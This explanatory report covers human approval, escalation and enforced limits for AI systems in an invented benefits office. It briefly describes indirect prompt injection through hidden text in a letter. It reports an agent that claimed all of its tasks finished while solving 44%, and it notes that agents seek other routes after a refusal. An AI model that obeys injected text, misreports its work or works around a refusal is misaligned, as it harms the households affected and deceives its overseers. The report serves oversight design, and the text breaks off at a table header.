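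The most recent of the three scales, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), describes the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper shows how one research agent, with a fixed model and tools, would handle the same request under each role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback but cannot edit the agent's output directly. An approver steps in only when the agent cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a password or agreement to a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch.

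The example shows that autonomy is a design decision and that even a capable agent can be required to ask before every action. But the user in this scale is whoever issued the request, which may be another AI agent, so "user as approver" does not guarantee that a person agreed, let alone a person with the decision right. The scale also has no level for an agent that acts alone within written limits and hands over everything else. Safin and Balta adapt the observer level roughly in this direction. Their supervisor reviews exceptions and can intervene, while the original observer can only switch the agent off. Two suppliers could therefore both advertise "level 5" but give an office quite different controls.

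### Why silence must not count as approval

A system that asks for approval and acts if no one answers in time is at level 6 on the ten-level scale. This is attractive because it is fast. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured tube in a nuclear reactor's steam generator, and compared level 5, where the system waits for approval, with levels 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, and level 7 was best for the operators' workload.

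A machine must also sometimes act when a person does not respond. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and avoids the collision. It should not wait for an answer, because the pilot may be unconscious.

But the authority for the manoeuvre comes from people who approved it long before the flight, not from the pilot's silence. They approved it for a situation in which doing nothing is almost certainly worse. This is delegated approval with a chance to intervene, and the case for it depends on the harm of waiting. In the invented office, waiting means that a household receives its existing benefit for a few more days. To end benefits whenever an officer had not objected within 48 hours, the head would have to defend delegated approval for ending benefits,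 which she has already ruled out.

An officer's silence also doesn't show whether she agrees with a request. She may be ill or have received forty other requests that morning, and the software cannot tell the difference. If it counts every silence as agreement, approvals will rise in the weeks when staff are absent or too busy to read the requests.

Each request therefore needs a safe default. For a benefit review, this is normally to keep paying the last authorised amount. This default can still do harm, because a household that no longer qualifies builds up a debt that the office may later reclaim. So an unanswered request should move to another person after a fixed time.

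### Why a system must not raise its own state

Raising a state means moving a step towards delegated approval. If the system could do this itself, the head's written limits would bind it only until it changed them. Tallam's architecture applies a principle from computer security that no one can pass on more authority than they hold. If the head gives the system authority over changes of up to €50, and the system hands part of the work to a second agent, that agent's limit cannot exceed €50.

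A good record does not justify automatically giving a system more authority. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time, within one class of action, and not carrying evidence over from one class to another. A thousand correct decisions to continue benefits would therefore not justify letting the system end them. Even within a class, a system's own report of success is weak evidence. In one set of 1,750 trials that Jarmak reports, a model submitted its work as finished every time, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of its tasks.

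Research on cockpits and control rooms gives some support for letting the computer decide when to switch on automation. Inagaki summarises laboratory experiments in which people had to handle several tasks at once. In one, where the workload could change abruptly, letting people switch on the automation helped less than letting the computer do it. In another, tired participants were less likely to switch it on when they should have. In a third, however, people managed resources more efficiently when the choice was theirs. The evidence is therefore mixed, and it concerns tasks in which a delay of seconds matters.

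The nearest equivalent in the housing office is a week with 300 escalated cases and capacity for 180. If the system responded by switching to delegated approval, it would clear the queue by removing people from the cases that need them most. The head can write a rule for such weeks in advance, for example to postpone reviews of households whose circumstances rarely change. The system may always move in the other direction by escalating a case or accepting a lower state, but every unnecessary escalation takes one of the 180 places.

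### The transition table

The table below lists the permitted moves in the invented office. Any move not listed is forbidden. The periods of two working days are also invented.

| Move | Event that causes it | Who may make it | What the office records | On a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up one state, from assist to recommend, human approval or delegated approval in turn | A review of finished cases supports it | The head | Evidence, new limits, date of the next review | The step keeps its present state |
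| Down by any number of states | Errors, new software or a change in the law | The head, a reviewer or the workflow software | Reason, time, cases already decided | None; the move is immediate |
| From human approval to action | Agreement to the prepared action | An officer with the decision right for that outcome | Name, time, documents she opened | No action; the case escalates after two working days |
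| From human approval to recommend, for one case | Refusal of the prepared action | The same officer | Her reason | The payment stays as it was |
| From any working state to escalate | A boundary signal or an officer's doubt | The AI system, the workflow software or any officer | The escalation message | The payment stays as it was; a deputy gets the case after two working days |
| From escalate back to the workflow | A decision on the open question | The recipient or the deputy | Decision and reasons | The case stays suspended and goes to the head |
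| From any state to stop | Suspicion of a serious or repeated error | Any officer or the workflow software | Time, reason, cases affected | The last authorised payments continue |
| From stop to a working state | A written order to restart | The person authorised to give it | Cause, repair, state after the restart | The halt continues |

A move up or down applies to a step in every later case, so it needs more care than a move that affects one household. "New software" is among the reasons for moving down because the evidence for the old state came from the old version. Feng and colleagues propose a similar rule for "autonomy certificates", with which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it.

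After a refusal, the officer makes the decision herself. In the example from Feng and colleagues, when the user rejects an agent's proposed report format, the agent offers others until the user accepts one. This is convenient for a report, but in a benefits case a single acceptance would decide the matter, however many proposals the officer had already refused.

### What an escalation message contains

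An escalated case is a suspended case that someone is responsible for. If the workflow only moves the file to a folder called "exceptions", the household waits and nobody has a duty to answer. The escalation message should contain five things. Suppose the rent form lists two people at the couple's address, but according to a hospital letter in the file, their daughter will be back in three months.

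- The recipient is a named reviewer with the authority to decide who counts as a member of the household.
- The reason is the specific open question: does the daughter still belong to the household while she is in hospital? "Low confidence" would not tell the reviewer where to look.
- The evidence consists of the form and the letter themselves, with the conflicting lines marked, and a note that the file contains no discharge date.
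- The options are to keep the present amount, to lower it, or to ask the couple for more information. The message gives the consequence of each and preselects none.
- The condition for resuming is that the reviewer records a decision. If she asks the couple for information, the condition is that it has arrived and she has read it. The present payment continues in the meantime.

The recipient is the easiest of these to get wrong. Safin and Balta's other example is a tool that matches people's projects with public funding programmes. When the tool cannot determine whether a project is eligible, it shows the applicant the programme with a note that eligibility is unconfirmed and leaves the applicant to judge. Safin and Balta count this as escalation. The note is honest and probably helpful, but applicants have no authority to decide their own eligibility, so under the definition used here the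 tool has disclosed the uncertainty without escalating it.

### Four borderline cases

Suppose the system lists the three possible outcomes for a household with the most likely one at the top. The state is recommend because an order of preference is a proposal, even though the supplier calls this assistance on the grounds that the officer sees every option. Listing the outcomes in the order they appear in the regulations would be assistance. If the system instead ranks the cases, and nobody authorises the order, it is setting the queue under delegated approval at best.

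A form with the new amount already filled in can belong to three different states, depending on how it is submitted. If the officer must choose an outcome before she can submit the form, it is a recommendation. If a single click on "confirm" changes the payment, the system has selected the outcome and the click is human approval. If the form submits itself at the end of the day, the step is under delegated approval, even though the screen looks the same. The quickest way to check for delegated approval is to open the form, close it without doing anything, and see whether the payment has changed the next morning.

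A summary is harder to classify because it has no button. "The daughter has left, so the household now has two members" gives the officer information but also leaves only one reasonable conclusion. The office should treat a summary as a recommendation if a reader can tell from it which outcome to choose. That rule misses summaries that steer the reader by omitting something, such as the hospital letter. To find those, the office could give one officer the full files and another only the summaries of the same files. If officers who read the summaries lower benefits more often than those who read the full files, the summaries count as recommendations, even if the supplier calls them something else.

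Finally, suppose the system lowers a benefit at once and an officer can undo the change for ten minutes. This is delegated approval, because nobody has agreed to the change when it takes effect, although some managers would call it human approval with a short delay. Safin and Balta treat the ability to undo an action as a property of the action, which does not determine who authorised it. The officer could also miss a ten-minute window that opens at 4:50 p.m. on a Friday, and undoing the change does not recall a letter that has already gone out.

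They describe a better design, "write staging", in which the system writes the change to a draft record and the payment record stays the same until somebody commits the draft. If the officer is inattentive, the household keeps its existing benefit, whereas with a ten-minute undo it would be left with a lower one.

### Limits belong in the workflow software

If the head writes all these rules into the model's instructions, such as "Never end a benefit without approval," the model will usually follow them but will still be able to break them. Jarmak makes this point about an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and its recovery data. The possible damage depended on what the agent was able to do, which a warning in the prompt would not have changed.

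Other people can also write text that the model reads. A household's letter might contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, to raise the benefit to the maximum. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Tallam proposes limiting what any such instruction can achieve, without relying on detecting it. If the system has no authority to raise a benefit by more than €50, the payment software rejects any larger increase, whatever the letter contains.

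Safin and Balta describe how to build such a refusal, which they call "tool fencing". The tool that carries out an action checks each request before acting on it. In the invented office, the system's account for the payment software would have no command for ending a benefit. The account could only create a draft, which an officer would have to commit with their own login. The software would reject any change above €50 and any attempt to fill in a field reserved for officers. These checks give the same result whichever model sends the request.

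If the software checked each request separately, a system with a limit of €50 could lower the same benefit by €50 in each of five weeks. The software therefore has to remember earlier actions and apply the limit to the household's total over, say, a year. Tallam criticises existing authorisation software for deciding each request independently. In his partial implementation, each decision took less than ten microseconds, so speed is no reason to skip the checks. He has not yet tested the full architecture with live agents, and he argues for its safety properties without proving them formally.

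An office can test its own controls more directly. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, which makes the rejected action impossible. Before launch, an officer should refuse a prepared change to a test household and see whether the payment changes anyway. She should also let a request expire and try to end a benefit using the system's account.

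Software enforces a limit just as reliably when the limit is wrong. The software for Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024, more than two years after parliament amended the rules. Workflow software also can't verify that an officer has read the file, only that an officer with the right login clicked "confirm".

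## When a human approval is a real decision

An officer who clicks "confirm" may have decided something about the household, or she may only have cleared an item from her list. The head of the invented housing-benefit office has reserved one outcome for people, ending a benefit, so she needs to know which of the two she is getting. The usual argument that approval makes a workflow safer has four premises:

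1. The approver can detect a wrong proposal.
2. She has the time and the information to do so.
3. She is free to refuse, and her refusal takes effect.
4. Her presence does not make other people less careful.

If all four premises hold, fewer wrong decisions take effect. Each premise can also hold partly. An officer who catches six in ten wrong proposals is still useful, as long as the head doesn't plan as though she catches all ten.

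### Can the approver detect the error?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. A benefits officer shows it when she ends a benefit because the system counted one month's overtime as regular pay, although the payslips are open on her screen, or when she overlooks a problem in the file because the system didn't flag it. If she has only a summary that omits a relevant hospital letter, her mistake isn't automation bias, because she never had that evidence.

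Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested doctors for this bias in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received correct advice throughout and scored about 85% on average. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored about 73%. These scores cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases with correct advice, the gap on the other three was about twice as large. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but it measured whether trained people notice that the machine is wrong, which is what matters for approval.

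Skill doesn't reliably protect people either. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six readers are too few to generalize about experts, but the result suggests that giving the hardest approvals to the most senior officer may not solve the problem.

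*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing among options, as an approver does. The combination tended to do best when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, the person tended to make the result worse.

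Those experiments predate today's agents, but later work has not removed the difficulty. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* cites controlled settings in which explanations or better interfaces made people more critical. It still describes overreliance as a recurring challenge, because seeing the AI's output can discourage people from judging for themselves. For the housing office, the meta-analysis suggests asking what an officer knows that the system does not. An officer who has spoken to the couple on the phone can improve on a good system, but one who just reads the same file more quickly probably can't.

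### Does she have the time and the information?

The invented office's reviewers don't have time to sign every case, and much office work now has the same problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that even the AI company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. This is an extreme case, since Anthropic uses agents far more heavily than a benefits office does, but the cause is general. Producing more proposals takes almost no extra work, while each one takes an officer as long to read as before.

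Programmers who use AI agents on their own computers have had to approve large numbers of actions for longer than most people, and many have given up reviewing each one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the action went through without a prompt. Some of these users had switched on a mode that allows everything, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which may be among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Such reports come from people who ran into trouble, so they can't be used to work out the share of approvals that fail.

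*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found the same habit in software practitioners' accounts. They described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The paper warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may only reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving. When the office considers raising a step's operating state, a year of approvals without a refusal is therefore weak evidence for delegated approval, because tired officers would produce the same record.

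Fewer prompts would help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that one of its coding tools asks for approval 84% less often when actions inside a sealed-off area of the computer go ahead automatically. This is delegated approval, though, and it is only as safe as the boundary of that area. The paper also finds that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the approver the least information. In the housing office, the equivalent would be "End award 4417, reason code 12". An officer can answer that in two seconds, but the prompt contains too little information for the answer to be a real decision.

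### Is she free to refuse?

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A refusal can fail even when the button works. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a permission. Suppose an officer refuses to let a system end a household's benefit. The system, which may suspend payments without asking, then suspends this one until the household sends more documents. The household goes without the payment either way. The refusal therefore has to cover any action that would have the same effect on that household.

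Refusing can also be harder than agreeing. If the form accepts a "yes" with one click but requires three paragraphs for a "no", and a manager asks about every "no", the officer has good reasons not to refuse, even with the right to do so.

Even people under no such pressure follow an AI's advice surprisingly often. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a data set and an AI coding agent, and asked them to recommend whether a fictional farm advisory programme should continue. The work involved four analytical choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option.

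They chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. This overstates the effect a little, since the figure would have been 50% without any influence. When the coin favoured option A, 86% chose A, compared with about 14% when it favoured option B. The difference of 72 percentage points is a better measure because it is roughly the share of choices that the coin decided. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But the agent's leans on the analytical choices and the recommendation together predicted 82% of the recommendations, against 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory, but it fits the pattern described earlier, in which whoever prepares the material has settled much of the question before anybody signs.

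Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that, among analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own, 60% changed their choice when the agent opposed it and 6% did so when the agent agreed. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

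Both options in the trial were reasonable, and a good argument is a proper reason to change one's mind, so the trial does not show that the analysts missed errors. The agents may have improved the work. Three of the 50 analysts made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without an agent, although those 11 were less experienced on average. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports that Anthropic named two limits of the trial, which covered a single task and used agents that the researchers had deliberately configured to take sides.

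For some decisions, though, deferring to the system is a problem even when its answer is defensible. For example, officers deciding whether two people at one address live as a couple could often defend either answer. If they follow the system in most of these cases, its tendency toward one answer becomes the office's policy on couples, even though nobody with the authority to set policy chose it.

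### Does approval make others careless?

The fourth premise gets the least attention, but a short calculation shows why it matters. Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong and the officer catches 60% of the wrong ones. Then 2% of all proposals are wrong and take effect anyway. Now suppose the supplier tests its next version less thoroughly because "a person checks everything", and the share of wrong proposals rises to 12.5%. If the officer still catches 60% of them, 5% of all proposals are wrong and take effect, the same share as if the original system had run without her. In general, if she catches a share *d* of the wrong proposals, her review no longer provides a net benefit once other people become careless enough to multiply the share of wrong proposals by 1/(1 − *d*).

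I know of no measurement of this multiplier in a benefits office, and the nearest evidence is indirect.

HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports research by Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues, who found that managers review an AI's work less carefully once they think of it as a coworker. A name and a job title seem to be enough to make a checker assume that some care has already gone into the work. The same could plausibly happen in the other direction, with a supplier who relies on the officer, but this is a guess.

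### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare field comparison. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to search for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Until August 2015 the system could issue a fraud finding with no human involvement, and the penalty could be four times the disputed amount. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) gives the results of the state's later review of these findings.

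| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had put the error rate at 93%, and people still often quote that figure.

Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate, which supports the argument for human approval. But the cases weren't randomly assigned, and if staff mostly handled those with clearer evidence, that explains part of the difference. The percentages also cover only fraud findings, so they don't show how much real fraud either method missed.

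The second row is more useful to the head of the housing office. The agency still made almost 10,000 false accusations when people were involved. "Some human involvement" can mean anything from a thorough investigation to a glance at a form, and a workflow chart would have shown a person at that step in all of these cases.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Several laws impose special duties when decisions are automated, so they have to define how much a person must be involved before a decision no longer counts as automated.

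Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, all with safeguards. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans, and it argued that it made no decisions itself. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Having a person make the final decision therefore does not by itself take the score outside Article 22 if that person nearly always follows it.

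The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and whoever assesses this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act permits more automated decisions than the old rule, but people keep the right to be told about the decision, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's example of a recruiter who also has the CVs shows what the regulator considers sufficient human involvement.

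The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology contain the most specific test. A business avoids the duties in these rules only if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to businesses, so they would cover a large private landlord but not a public housing office.

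| Law | The rules on automated decisions apply if | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing, which can include a score that others follow closely | In force; the European Commission proposed a new wording in November 2025 |
| UK Act of 2025 | No person had a meaningful part in the decision | These provisions took effect in February 2026 |
| California's rules | No person with the knowledge and authority to change the decision analysed the output | In force since January 2026; businesses must comply with these duties from January 2027 |

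An office that relies on Article 22 should check whether the Commission's proposal has become law. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026.

An officer in the invented office who confirms forty prepared letters in an hour from the summaries alone would probably fail all three tests. A second officer, who reads each file for half an hour and has full authority to refuse, passes all three even though she makes the same mistake about overtime as the system. The tests cover premises two and three, which concern time, information and freedom, but not the first. An officer's approvals can therefore be lawful even if she never catches an error.

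Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes a little further for high-risk systems. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that this could easily become a checklist. An auditor could tick a box once someone has told the officer about automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan had training too, so the tick would not show that the officer can avoid the bias.

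### Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they do harm in two ways. First, people mostly cannot perform the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies make governments' use of flawed systems seem legitimate, because a minister can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who signs off. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame despite having had little control over the result, and the people who bought the system avoid it.

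The first half of this is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is good but uneven. The doctors missed many errors and caught others. Michigan's staff were wrong far too often, but less often than the software. An office can reply that it designs the approval process and can test whether the design works before relying on it. Langer and colleagues describe tests in which researchers record whether overseers working with a system for a set period notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. They acknowledge that the tests need people trained in experiments, and that the results may not hold in another office or after a software update.

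Green's proposal is close to this reply. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review before adoption. The remaining disagreement is about what happens after a failed test. If the head would keep the system running whatever the result, Green is right, because the test is then just another document that makes a bad system look respectable. The reply succeeds only if she has written down, before the test, which result would move the step to a lower operating state.

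Testing approvers also cannot correct an unfair rule, and neither can approving individual cases. If the regulations count a student's loan as income, the household is worse off even when every officer applies them perfectly.

### Designing an approval that can fail a test

The simplest remedy is for the officer to read the file and record an outcome before the screen shows the system's proposal. This counters anchoring, the pull of a number or answer that a person has already seen. In an experiment that The Transmitter also describes, manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents as strongly as they influenced students, but the estate agents largely denied it. Judging first takes as long as working without the system, so the head might require it for every decision to end a benefit but only for a random tenth of smaller changes. The first answer must also stay on record. The analysts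 who had stated a view often abandoned it when the agent disagreed, and nobody could have known this without their earlier answers. When the two answers differ, the office can ask for a second approver.

Written reasons are weaker evidence of a real decision than they seem, because 77% of those analysts gave the agent's arguments as their own. An officer who must explain her decision can copy the system's explanation in good faith. The form should ask for something she can get only from the file, such as which document shows the date the daughter left, and what evidence weighs against ending the benefit. It should also require the same effort for a "yes" as for a "no".

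An office should test the approval screen itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent. Two of the interfaces showed the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other arranged them around the combined consequences of the agent's actions. An office can copy this design by comparing two groups of officers who see the same facts arranged differently, since any difference between the groups must come from the arrangement or from chance. The test should include legitimate requests as well as unsafe ones, because otherwise a screen that frightens officers into refusing everything will look like the best.

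To test the first premise directly, the office seeds the normal queue with invented files containing deliberate mistakes and counts how many the officers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this test for the people who authorise important decisions at AI companies and cites two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the test's organisers already know. AI companies' automated monitors have undergone such tests, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind them.

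In the housing office, a seeded file might contain a hospital letter that the summary omits, or a payslip with the overtime counted twice. The payment software must recognise the invented household and block any payment or letter. Officers should know that some files are seeded, but not which ones. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate everyday performance.

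Small tests also prove little. If officers catch all of 20 seeded errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Catching 100 out of 100 lowers that limit to 3%, but checking 100 files at half an hour each takes 50 hours. Seeded errors also only include mistakes that somebody thought of. Data & Society (2026), after fieldwork on AI agents in a biology laboratory, treats auditing after the event as necessary but limited. The office needs such audits too, because a fresh check of finished cases can find kinds of error that the next round of seeded files should include.

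### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The override rate, the share of proposals that officers refuse or change, doesn't show how many wrong proposals they approve. Managers like it because the software counts it automatically and a low rate looks like a sign of a good system. Suppose officers in the invented office override 2% of the system's proposals to end a benefit. If 2% of the proposals are wrong and the officers catch them all, no household wrongly loses its benefit. If 20% are wrong and the officers catch one in ten, 18 of every 100 proposals wrongly end a household's benefit.

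A high rate is no clearer, because officers may be refusing correct proposals. The override rate *o* depends on three things: the share of proposals that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong ones that officers override (*d*), and the share of correct ones that they override by mistake (*f*):

*o* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The software measures only *o*. Seeded errors provide an estimate of *d*, and seeded files with correct proposals provide one of *f*. The head can then solve for the number she actually wants:

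*e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose that over a year officers override 5% of 1,000 proposals to end a benefit, catch 60% of the seeded errors and wrongly refuse 1% of the seeded correct proposals. Then *e* is 0.04 / 0.59, or 6.8%, so about 68 of the proposals were wrong. The officers stopped about 41 of them, and about 27 households lost a benefit they should have kept. This estimate assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the seeded errors are easier to spot, officers catch less than 60% of the real errors, and more than 27 households wrongly lost a benefit.

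## Signals that a case should go to a person: missing evidence, conflict and novelty

Even a careful reviewer can correct only the cases that reach her. The invented housing-benefit office has room to review 180 of the week's 1,000 cases, and it should use those places for cases that the system is likely to get wrong or has no authority to settle. It finds them with boundary signals, which are observable signs that a case lies outside what the head designed the current operating state to handle. A missing March payslip is a usable signal because two officers who open the same file can agree that it is missing, whereas they may disagree about whether the file "looks tricky".

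### Fixed triggers and estimated signals

Some signals are fixed triggers, which the workflow software can look up without a model and with the same result every time. In the invented office, one is a change of more than €50 a month. Another is an action that nobody can reverse, such as telling a landlord that the rent payments will end. A third is a household's request to speak to a person. The head of the office has also barred the system from handling some categories of household, such as people who keep their address secret from a violent relative, so belonging to one of these categories is a trigger too.

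Other signals are estimates. Software has to judge whether a letter contradicts a form or whether a file is unusual, and it will sometimes miss a problem or raise a false alarm. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes fixed rules for explicitly restricted actions and a language model for ambiguous ones. Its example of an email agent also shows that a fixed trigger can become an estimate. A person had to approve each email after the agent generated it. To confirm that the email existed, the software used a language model, which read the activity log and found the time-stamped entry. An ordinary program could have looked up the entry without any risk of misreading it.

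An office should keep a trigger fixed wherever it can. A request for a person is easy to detect if every form has a box for it, but easy to overlook on the third page of a handwritten letter. But fixed triggers don't show whether a proposal is right, so a €49 cut based on a misread payslip sets off none of them.

### Evidence gaps

A case has an evidence gap when information needed for the decision is missing, out of date or unsupported. To find missing information, the office lists the evidence each outcome requires. For example, before anyone lowers a benefit because a daughter has moved out, the file must show that she left, when, and that she isn't coming back soon.

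The list of required evidence has to follow from the question, because a file with many documents can still lack the one that matters. According to *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026), a language model should usually decline to answer when the answer depends on two facts and the text contains only one. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) notes that software can't detect a missing link if it scores each document separately. The invented couple's rent form and hospital letter are both relevant, but neither gives a discharge date.

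The list also needs to state how long each document remains valid as evidence, which depends on what it proves. A payslip might count for three months, whereas a birth certificate doesn't expire. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) applies the same idea to rules. Its proposed software would discard every text that does not apply in the jurisdiction, was not in force on the date of the decision, or is no longer valid, before searching the rest for relevant passages. If nothing remained, it would report that it lacked a sufficient basis for an answer. Sarker has tested the framework only on simulated decisions, but an office could build this filter with an ordinary database.

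The system's own summaries also need checking. Software can split a summary into claims and look for a passage in the file that supports each one. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which tests descriptions of neighbourhoods, separately checks whether a claim could have come from the supplied data and whether it is correct. In one description, the model gave a number of restaurants that contradicted the data and counted stations when the data contained nothing about them. The equivalent errors in a benefit file would be a wage copied wrongly from a payslip and savings that no document mentions.

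Tools that check for unsupported content are useful but not reliable enough to close a case. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) counts trained verifiers among the most accurate, but their training data may not resemble the documents they later have to check. Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat varying answers as suspect, but this misses any made-up claim that the model repeats every time. *FaithLens* (2025) adds that even general-purpose detectors perform unevenly across tasks.

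People can also disagree about what "supported" means. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries and found that readers could confirm a substantial proportion only with outside knowledge. For instance, an article about "the green jacket" supports a claim about who won the Masters golf tournament only for readers who know what the jacket is. A benefits office can reduce this disagreement by listing the outside facts the check may use, such as which allowances don't count as income.

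### A return journey that nobody recorded

In one British case, a workflow treated missing evidence as proof. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which people can generally claim only while they live in the UK. In August 2025 it began a large search of airline travel data for recipients who had moved abroad. When the data suggested a long absence, HMRC suspended the payment immediately and asked the person for evidence of residence.

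HMRC knew that a booking doesn't prove that anyone travelled, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). In a pilot the year before, staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that the person still worked in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC had to use temporary staff for the rollout, considered the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, across the land border, therefore looked as though they had never returned.

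Marks (2026), who heads HMRC, gave a parliamentary committee the results of the search up to 27 July 2026. In some 14,400 of about 23,700 closed cases, the person had been eligible all along. In Northern Ireland, this was true of 744 out of 826. The search also found about 9,300 people who were not eligible, so a missing return journey was a reasonable ground for asking questions, but a poor reason to stop the money before asking them. When HMRC restarted the search in March 2026, it gave people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments.

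### Do language models notice what is missing?

Models often fail to point out such gaps by themselves. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the supplied passages were insufficient. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions for which the passages were sufficient. Larger models don't solve the problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to answer when they should have declined. It also cites a fact-checking competition in which no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

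Partial evidence is especially risky because it can lead a model to guess when it should decline to answer. *CLADE* (2026) gave small models either a page that omitted the answer or a page that gave only the answer's general category. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of the time with the first kind of page but only 55.3% with the second. *EvOrderBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when it asked models which of two actions came first in a video. Most open models tended to answer when the frames showed only one of the actions, sometimes after correctly stating that the other was missing. In the same way, a benefits system that received a letter mentioning "a change in the household" might guess who had left.

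It helps to ask what is missing separately from what to decide. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method that asks a model several times which information the text lacks, then checks the resulting claim against the text. The office can compare these suggestions with its required-evidence list, which might also be incomplete. Each suggestion should name the part of the case it concerns. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that a model may need to abstain on some parts of a question and answer others. The couple's file may be enough to calculate their income but not to decide whether their daughter still belongs to the household.

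### Four kinds of conflict

A case contains a conflict when sources, rules, model outputs or people's judgments differ on something that affects the outcome. The examples in the table are invented.

| Conflict between | Example | How the office detects it |
|---|---|---|
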